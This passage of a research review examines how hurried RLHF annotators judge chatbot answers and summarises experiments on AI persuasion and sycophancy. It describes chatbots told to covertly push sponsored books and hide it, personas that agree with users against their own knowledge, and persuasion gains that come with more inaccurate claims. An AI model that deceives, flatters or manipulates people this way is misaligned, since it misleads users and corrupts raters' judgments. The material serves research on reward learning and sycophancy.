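The best-reported case is Google's. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to documents seen by Bloomberg, contractors had as little as three minutes to audit a chatbot's answer, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Raters who compared two chatbot answers had between 60 seconds and several minutes, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. Some said they were guessing because they had no time to look things up. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". In September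 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the timer for contractors who rated Google's AI had been cut from 30 minutes to 15. Fifteen minutes is still far longer than the 2023 limits, though the tasks may also have been longer.

Complaints about time are common elsewhere too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. Of those given an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they lacked adequate training for. The survey circulated on social media and through workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. It also covered jobs other than rating, such as content moderation.

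Logged times avoid the problem of who chooses to answer. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,200 judgments by 32 professional annotators. Each annotator read a short conversation and two possible replies, then chose the more helpful or the more harmless one, or neither. Judgments took an average of 56 seconds for harmlessness and 57 for helpfulness, and half of all judgments took less than about 48 seconds. The researchers removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, so these times may exclude some silent reading as well as breaks.

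Harder comparisons take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators were given a document and compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about it. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes. Marking good and bad passages as well added only 36 seconds.

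The table shows how much text a person could read once in each of these times. The amounts are based on 238 words a minute, the average for English non-fiction in Brysbaert's review *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019).

| Task | Time | Words readable once |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two short replies (He and colleagues) | 57 seconds, average | 230 |
| Choice between two chatbot answers at Google (Search Engine Land) | 60 seconds, shortest limit | 240 |
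| Audit of a chatbot answer at Google (Fortune) | 3 minutes, shortest limit | 710 |
| Choice between two long answers with a source (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7 minutes, average | 1,660 |
| Rating task at Google in 2025 (*Guardian*) | 15 minutes, limit | 3,570 |

Someone with a minute can read a short exchange and two brief replies but can hardly check a fact in either.

Participants in the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues spent nine minutes on one political issue, over about seven turns. That leaves about 77 seconds per turn, including typing. Per message, they may have had little more time than an annotator with two short replies, and less than annotators with long answers. The clearer difference is that participants could return to the same issue turn after turn, whereas an annotator starts on a new subject with every task.

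A short response time doesn't prove that a judgment was shallow, because some choices are easy. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. If one reply is gibberish, a careful annotator needs only a few seconds, so filtering out careless labels by speed alone would also remove many of the clearest ones. Response times also vary with the annotator's reading speed and the difficulty of the task, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare them only within similar groups, such as the judgments of a single annotator.

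### What short attention does to preference labels

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, has worked out what limited attention would do to a reward model. The starting point is a formula for the log odds that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem after full consideration, and $\beta$ is the attention the annotator gives to that difference. The term $\eta$ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as habit, the order of the answers or an eye-catching format. With $\eta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

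Suppose A is better by two points. An attentive annotator ($\beta = 1$) prefers it 88% of the time. If the advantage is hard to see and $\beta$ falls to 0.1, that drops to 55%. An attentive annotator would also prefer A 55% of the time if it were better by only 0.2 points. The labels alone don't distinguish a small difference from a large one that annotators overlooked, so a reward model trained only on them scores the two answers almost equally in both cases.

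Now suppose B is more polished, which shifts the judgment half a point in its favor ($\eta = -0.5$). The attentive annotator still prefers A 82% of the time, but the inattentive one only 43%. The polish has the same strength in both cases, but it shifts the majority preference to B only when the annotator pays little attention to the content, as we would expect from the two theories of persuasion.

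Inattention that varies from pair to pair can put answers in the wrong order even when most annotators choose the better answer in each pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst, and each pair is compared 100 times. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats each of the others by only 55 to 45. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B wins 73 to 27. A wins 110 comparisons in total and B wins 118. When all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by total wins, so the reward model ranks B above A, and more labels of the same kind would not correct the error.

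When the only problem is a weak signal, more labels help, but many more are needed. In Xing's analysis, the number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with $1/\beta^2$. If raters give a tenth of the attention, a company needs about a hundred times as many labels. Ten hurried judgments would then be worth much less than one careful one, even though they may cost about the same.

The evidence that real preferences behave this way is indirect. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The votes contained more cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, than chance would produce, so no single set of scores could reproduce them. Uneven attention would cause this, but so would visitors who care about different things. In separate perception experiments, people's choices improved as the difference between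 the options grew, at rates that varied sixfold from person to person.

In a study by He and colleagues, annotators called 44% of pairs equal on harmlessness, while AI judges given no examples did so for at most 2%. Perhaps nearly half the pairs were equally harmless, or perhaps annotators missed the differences in the minute they spent. The researchers think neutral choices probably come from several thought processes, which their data do not separate.

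### Ten minutes or thirty with a chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, directly varied the time people had for a task that required judgment about sources. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the results of 393, excluding those who had reloaded the page during the study. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

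Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could answer questions about the documents. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors such as invented facts.

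| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end when the time limit was 10 minutes, but worse essays when it was 30 minutes. This interaction between time limit and timing of access was statistically significant. However, no two groups differed significantly in essay score at 30 minutes, so it is less certain that early access hurts at 30 minutes than that it helps at 10.

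The extra 20 minutes added about three points for people who never had the chatbot and 1.2 for those who had it throughout. One reason may be that people with the chatbot stopped looking for arguments of their own. With more time, people without it added about two arguments, while those with constant access added almost none beyond those the chatbot had supplied.

People who had the chatbot throughout also knew the sources less well. When given 30 minutes, they recalled one fewer document than people without it and correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44%. The two groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so asking annotators whether they judged carefully may reveal little.

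The experiment did not test persuasion, since the chatbot did not argue for a position. In testing, Zhi and colleagues found no case in which it misrepresented a document. Relying on it was therefore a sensible way to save time, and the essay scores do not show what would have happened if it had been wrong. The result hints that the order of work may matter for annotators. An annotator comparing AI answers with a source document could read the answers first and let them guide how they read the source, or read the source first. If the pattern carries over, a longer time limit would improve judgments more among annotators who read the source first.

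### What follows for annotators

Annotators are probably more motivated than survey participants, because companies select and pay them and may check their work. A bonus for accuracy could motivate them further. Their ability to judge answers carefully is more doubtful. Both theories predict that people will rely on cues when they have a minute per comparison and don't know the subject, and motivation cannot make up for a lack of time or knowledge. The prediction is strongest for long or technical answers on a short timer, where cues such as length and confidence are easier to see than errors, and weakest for short answers with obvious faults.

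Under the signal detection formula for pairs, a judge with a discriminability of 1.5 chooses a wrong answer over a right one 22% of the time if the wrong answer is more persuasive by 0.4. If time pressure halves discriminability to 0.75, the figure rises to 40%. If it also doubles the effect of the persuasive wording, the figure is 51%, slightly worse than chance. The halving and doubling are assumptions, since nobody has measured either in annotators.

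According to both theories, cue-based opinions fade faster and affect behaviour less than opinions based on thought. These differences matter in an attitude-change experiment with a follow-up a month later, but they don't protect a rating task from shallow judgments, because the annotator records the label at once.

More time also has limits as a remedy. In these experiments, a "strong" argument is one that people find convincing when they think about it, but it need not be true. Researchers usually identify strong arguments by testing them beforehand. The strong arguments for the examination were full of statistics, and a language model can invent statistics. An annotator who reads every word but can't check the claims may give a fabricated figure more weight than a hurried colleague who skims past it. That annotator needs knowledge or a source to consult, as well as the time to use it.

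It is also unclear what counts as a cue in a rating task. The writing style of a message about examinations has no bearing on whether examinations are a good idea, but an annotator asked which of two replies is more helpful has good reason to reward clear writing. When the request is for a short story, the annotator is mostly judging the writing. The theories apply most directly to requests with a checkable answer.

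A direct test would randomly assign working annotators to short or long time limits and give them right and wrong answers, each in both plain and persuasive wording. If the theories are right, persuasive wording should increase errors more under the short limit. No such experiment seems to exist. Zhi and colleagues mention two earlier studies of how time pressure affects people's agreement with an AI's recommendations. Agreeing with a recommendation is closer to annotation than essay writing is, but it still differs from choosing between two answers and doesn't show how much the wording contributes.

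## Attitude experiments comparing conversation with a single message

Most annotators judge finished answers, whereas the largest experiments on AI persuasion put people in a conversation. If the conversation produces much of the effect, those experiments overstate how much one written answer can change the attitudes of the person rating it. Few researchers have compared the two formats directly. Even on the more widely studied question of whether AI persuades better than people do, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) could pool only 12 results, seven from single messages and five from conversations.

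### The advantage of conversation in the largest study

Hackenburg and colleagues made the comparison twice in their UK experiments, which covered 707 political positions. They randomly assigned some participants to read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the AI that wrote it. A message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points on the 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The researchers report the gains from conversation as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

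The single message produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation in less than a tenth of the time. Reading its 200 words takes about 50 seconds, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The comparison does not show what produced the other third. People who talked with the AI could raise objections and get a reply, but they also read far more text and spent longer on the issue.

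### Studies that found no clear advantage

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found almost no difference between the formats. Their 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Each participant then either discussed all five questions on Telegram or read a short paragraph on each before answering again. Half had an AI partner, based on GPT-4, and half had a human one. With the AI, people changed 19.2% of their answers after a conversation and 18.4% after reading. With a human partner, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%.

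This experiment was small for comparing conversation with a single message. Each of the four groups had 50 people and 250 answers, so the difference of 0.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about seven points either way. A study of this size would miss a 41% increase in changed answers from conversation about half the time. Yes-or-no answers also don't show changes in opinion too small to make someone switch sides.

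The conversations may also have contained little that wasn't in the paragraphs. The bot had to cover five topics in one chat and was instructed to be concise, and a second model summarised each message before the participant saw it. Havin and Kleinman suggest that a well-organised paragraph may already contain everything persuasive, making further exchange redundant.

The results of two larger American studies are harder to attribute to chance or short messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 people on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read one generic message, and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation, in which the AI either argued directly or encouraged them to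 find their own reasons to change position. All four approaches shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The samples were large enough to detect a difference of two points, and the researchers checked that GPT-4 made similar arguments in all four approaches.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had one group read a list of arguments about immigration and another talk with GPT-4o, which had the same list. Both treatments were meant to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The text did so at least as well as the chatbot, and the difference was not significant. People enjoyed the chatbot more and felt that it dealt better with their own concerns. Neither enjoyment nor the sense that their concerns were addressed predicted a change of opinion once Walter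 controlled for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source, though this analysis is only correlational.

| | Conversation | Single text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2 to 10 turns on one issue | 200-word message by the same model | Conversation ahead by 2.94 and 3.60 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | 6 turns on one issue | One message with similar arguments | No clear difference |
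| Walter | Chat based on a fixed list of arguments | The same list | No significant difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | One chat about five issues | Five short paragraphs | 19.2% and 18.4% of answers changed |

Conversation had a clear advantage over a single message only in studies that did not limit how much new material the AI could introduce. The studies also differ in country, topic and model, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that the extra material caused the advantage. Comparisons within a single study provide better evidence.

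### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density. On a sample of messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among models that the big companies had post-trained themselves.

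Techniques that depend on the particular listener did worse. An AI told either to draw out the participant's views before arguing or to appeal to the participant's moral values was less persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added just 0.43 points.

The choice of instruction could raise persuasiveness by up to 27%, and post-training could raise it by up to 51%. For example, using a reward model to select replies raised the persuasiveness of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9. Companies' ordinary post-training also mattered. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. By comparison, the researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in initial training adds 1.59 points.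 OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether human ratings contributed to the change.

The gains in persuasion usually came with a loss of accuracy. Another model with web search judged 81% of the AI's claims accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts lowered the share from 78% to 62%. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's. The researchers picked out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instruction and training should have been the most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

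Being false does not seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making many claims.

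The same process could occur in RLHF even if no annotator prefers errors. If annotators give credit for claims they have no time to check, training will favour answers with more claims, and some of the added claims will be wrong. But accuracy does not always fall when persuasion is the goal. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same.

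### An AI that writes as briefly as a person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of what makes a conversation persuasive. It compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader argued by text for one of ten UK policy positions, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. The AI was more persuasive than every group, by 4.1 to 8.2 points. The smallest gap was with debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

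The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers therefore added a condition that held the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed. In that condition, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

| | Unrestricted AI | AI with human-length messages |
|---|---|---|
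| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Words in a whole conversation, approximately | 1,900 | 350 |
| Factual claims per conversation, approximately | 37 | 12 |
| Movement in opinion, approximately | 14 points | 10 points |

Participants had equal chances to object and get a reply in both conditions, so a lack of back-and-forth can't explain the four-point loss. They also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, both by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. They felt less understood, by about seven points.

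The restriction changed length and speed together, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to the number of claims. A pause of a minute and a half gives people time to think of counterarguments. But the number of claims also predicted differences between human persuaders. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

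The researchers offer three possible reasons why making many claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. If people are responding to the number of claims, the theories of careless judgment predict that hurried annotators will be especially susceptible, but if people have to take in each claim, hurry would weaken the effect.

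The restricted AI still moved opinion by almost 10 points with about 350 words, compared with 6 or 7 points for a 200-word message in the earlier study. Conversation may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different models, topics and control groups.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the unrestricted AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They argue that even this remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The number of claims is also not a general measure of influence, because Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that information changed attitudes but not behaviour.

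### A chatbot with and without instructions to persuade

People may trust a chatbot's recommendation simply because it comes in a conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separated the effect of the chat format from that of an instruction to persuade. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue and let them keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

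Some participants used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that listed these books first but described them neutrally. The rest used a chatbot that was told to steer people towards the sponsored books. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
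|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the same chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. Warning people and labelling the books did not significantly reduce this effect, so knowing that an answer may be slanted might not do much to protect annotators. Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book as often as the others, which suggests that they had not just given in to pressure.

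These results make it unlikely that people approve of whatever a chatbot tells them. However, no group read persuasive descriptions without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much of the 34 points required a conversation. Books are also a matter of taste, and participants had little reason to resist a suggestion, whereas an annotator looking for errors has more reason to. The model that an annotator rates resembles the neutral chatbot at first, but training on ratings could make it more like the persuasive one.

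### Single messages and the size of the model

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) provide the largest body of evidence on single messages in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, later published in the journal PNAS. They had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues. Nearly 26,000 American adults then gave their opinion on an issue, most of them after reading a message. A control group read none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, close to the figures for single messages in the UK.

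Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which was probably less than a fortieth of their size.

The researchers looked for features that could explain why larger models were more persuasive. Length, readability and the use of moral or emotional language did not reliably predict a model's persuasiveness. The only reliable predictor was whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The advanced models already had the highest possible score on this measure. Once the researchers adjusted for it, size no longer made a significant difference.

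Two answers from one modern model will normally both be coherent and on topic, so neither has this advantage over the other when an annotator compares them. But the study does not rule out other advantages, because the researchers did not count factual claims, the messages were too similar in length for length to matter much, and no one had trained the models to persuade.

The variation between messages is more relevant to preference labels than the average effect is. After allowing for differences between models and between issues, the persuasiveness of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Two messages from the same model on the same issue would differ by nearly four points on average, though part of this may be because models are more persuasive on some issues than on others. A company that repeatedly picks the more persuasive of two answers could exploit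 that variation even if its model never gets larger.

### What a single rated output can contain

A single output can contain many claims. The AI restricted to human-length messages made about 3.4 claims per 100 words. At that rate, a 200-word answer could contain about seven claims, and a 1,100-word answer could contain as many as the unrestricted AI made in an entire conversation.

An output can't reply to objections that occur to the annotator while reading, so it has to answer them in advance. The evidence so far suggests that this makes it only a little less persuasive, since tailoring arguments and responding better to people's concerns brought small gains or none. But none of these experiments isolated the effect of replying to objections. Researchers could test this by having an AI send some participants messages prepared for someone else, with the same number of claims, and seeing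 whether those messages persuade them less.

Annotators also spend less time on a short output than people spend in a conversation. The minute or so that He and colleagues recorded for a pair of short replies is about as long as it takes to read one 200-word message.

The experiments with single messages are therefore a better guide to how people rate a short output. Going by the UK comparison, a conversational result has to be reduced by about a third to estimate the effect of a single message. That estimate still compares a message with no message, so the gap of about four points between messages is more relevant to a choice between two answers.

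The distinction between a conversation and a single message matters less when outputs are long. The annotators studied by CH-Wang and colleagues had time to read nearly as much text per comparison as the unrestricted AI wrote in a conversation, but had to divide that time between two answers and a source document. A long research report could contain more claims than most of the conversations in these experiments, and an annotator would have less time to check each one.

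Rating replies during a conversation also narrows the gap. In Bai and colleagues' project, either of the two replies could respond to an objection the worker had just raised. Both replies followed the same earlier conversation, so any general goodwill it had created would not favor one over the other, but a change of belief might. For example, if the AI had wrongly convinced a worker early on that two medicines were safe together, the worker might later prefer a reply that assumed this over one that corrected it. If workers score a conversation as a whole, everything the AI said can affect the score, so the conversational experiments are the better guide.

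## Experiments that measure both approval and belief change

An annotator can approve of an argument without believing its conclusion, for example by giving top marks to a well-argued essay for abolishing inheritance while still thinking that people should be able to leave money to their children. Readers can also believe a response they dislike. Someone may find a chatbot's reply curt and rate it poorly, yet believe its warning against combining two medicines. People sometimes even act on advice they neither believe nor approve of. A programmer facing a deadline may run a chatbot's suggested fix while doubting that it will work and finding the explanation poor.

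Adoption has two parts, belief and action, which researchers measure separately. RLHF rewards only approval. This would matter little if the outputs that won the most approval also changed the most minds, and persuasion experiments would then be a good guide to what training selects. Researchers can check whether the same outputs do both by measuring approval and belief change in one study.

### Messages that seem persuasive and messages that persuade

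Before a campaign starts, people who design health campaigns and advertisements have long shown draft messages to members of the audience, asked which is more convincing, and used the winner. This relies on the ratings predicting which message will actually be more persuasive. *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe, 2018) reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both the ratings and the actual effects. The message rated as more persuasive was the more persuasive one in 58% of the pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about eight points, so the true rate could be close to 50% or as high as 66%.

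Noise may explain part of the mismatch between ratings and measured effects. If two messages have nearly equal effects, a small experiment will often rank them in the wrong order, and correct ratings will then look mistaken.

An older paper by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, seems to conflict with O'Keefe's 58%. It pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude afterwards. But that correlation is across people, while the 58% comes from comparing messages. Suppose three people rate leaflet A at 4, 6 and 8, and their opinions move by 3, 5 and 7 points. Three others rate leaflet B at 3, 5 and 7, and their opinions move by 4, 6 and 8 points. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and movement is 0.83, because some people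 are more receptive than others to whatever they read. But A has the higher average rating, and B has the larger average effect. Preference labels in RLHF also come from comparing messages, so the 58% is the more relevant figure.

### Four personas of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured approval and opinion change with a current chatbot. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions to create four personas:

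- The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.
- The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user's view first and raised any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona agreed with the user even against its own knowledge and never said that the user was wrong.
- The baseline persona had no such instructions.

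Automated tests confirmed that the personas differed in behaviour but very little in knowledge. All four answered between 53% and 54% of neutral general-knowledge questions correctly. When a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, the objective persona finished with 81.9% correct and the hard-sycophantic one with 8.7%. The baseline was already fairly agreeable. On one set of two-option questions, where 50% would be neutral, it chose the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona.

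In the first of two experiments, 200 adults in the United States discussed three proposals with one chatbot persona: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they reported their agreement with the proposal and their confidence, both on five-point scales. They then rated the chatbot.

The objective persona did worst, with an average respect rating of 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. After adjustment for topic and starting views, it scored 0.71 to 0.81 points below the other three personas on respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points below them on satisfaction. People also trusted it less than the baseline, by about half a point. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly better than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust.

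| Persona | Correct after repeated pushback | Discussions in which opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell | Average gain in email score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

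Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, and the persona made no significant difference to how often.

In the second experiment, 198 other participants wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from their persona, which could not rewrite the text for them. An AI judge scored the drafts but was not told which persona had given the feedback. People with the objective persona added 15 words on average, and those with the soft-sycophantic persona added 7, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality.

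### Whether the samples could have shown a difference

In the first experiment, each persona had about 50 participants and 149 discussions. If every discussion were independent, the difference between two personas would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 16 points, such as 37% against 53%. But one person's three discussions probably resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the true difference would have to be about 19 points to have the same chance of being detected.

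The objective persona changed opinions 1.6 percentage points less often than the baseline, but the true gap could be more than ten points in either direction. Detecting a five-point gap reliably would take about 1,500 discussions per persona, ten times as many as the experiment had. The differences in approval were large enough to show clearly in this sample.

A count of changed opinions also doesn't show the direction of change, which differed here. People who talked with the objective persona moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than people who had the baseline, a statistically significant difference. This need not mean that they moved away from their own original view. Their confidence was also more likely to fall, although the overall test for differences in falling confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. So the personas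 influenced people differently, and the least popular chatbot may well have made people reconsider the most.

The email experiment has a similar limit. Its margin of error for final quality was about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5, so one persona would have had to add about 0.2 points more than another for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. But the whole process of feedback and revision raised scores by only 0.30 points. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and a short complaint may not have given them much to improve.

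We also don't know what people disliked about the objective persona. Its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise, be brief, and disagree when warranted, so Naveed and Fain can't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid whichever one people disliked, and possibly both. But if the problem is tone, a company could fix it without giving up any accuracy.

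### Sycophantic chatbots

Several larger experiments deliberately made chatbots sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to treat each participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people with the sycophantic version considered themselves more in the right than those with the other version, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

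In this experiment, approval and belief moved together. However, the comparison chatbot told people they had behaved badly, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference in conviction came from flattery raising it and how much came from criticism lowering it. To the extent that criticism lowered it, the critical chatbot changed people's minds even though it got worse ratings.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing what drives approval and what drives belief change. In three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The change in attitudes came from a one-sided selection of facts,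 while people's enjoyment came from being validated. If ratings mostly reflect enjoyment, training on them would favour validation, whereas an experiment that measures attitudes would mainly detect the effect of the selected facts.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for any task in which raters judge objectivity, because a rater who shares an output's bias may not notice it.

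Becoming more certain is a change of belief too, though one that a question about which side people are on would miss. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example. Someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer is likely to hear that they are, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Agreement that would have come either way is not evidence, but the user may not know that. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a view and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80% of true views and 40% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing it agree should raise the user's confidence to

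$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 82\%$$

If the chatbot in fact agrees with 80% of all views, true or false, the user should have stayed at 70%.

Approval can rise without such a gain in confidence. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

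The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and were more inclined to act on the advice, but they were not significantly more certain of their views. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one is fairer than comparing it with a critical one.

People do not always approve more of a more sycophantic chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in most cases then talked with a chatbot before deciding. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the choices of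 people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with having no chatbot. A version told to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, and people rated it less useful and less enjoyable.

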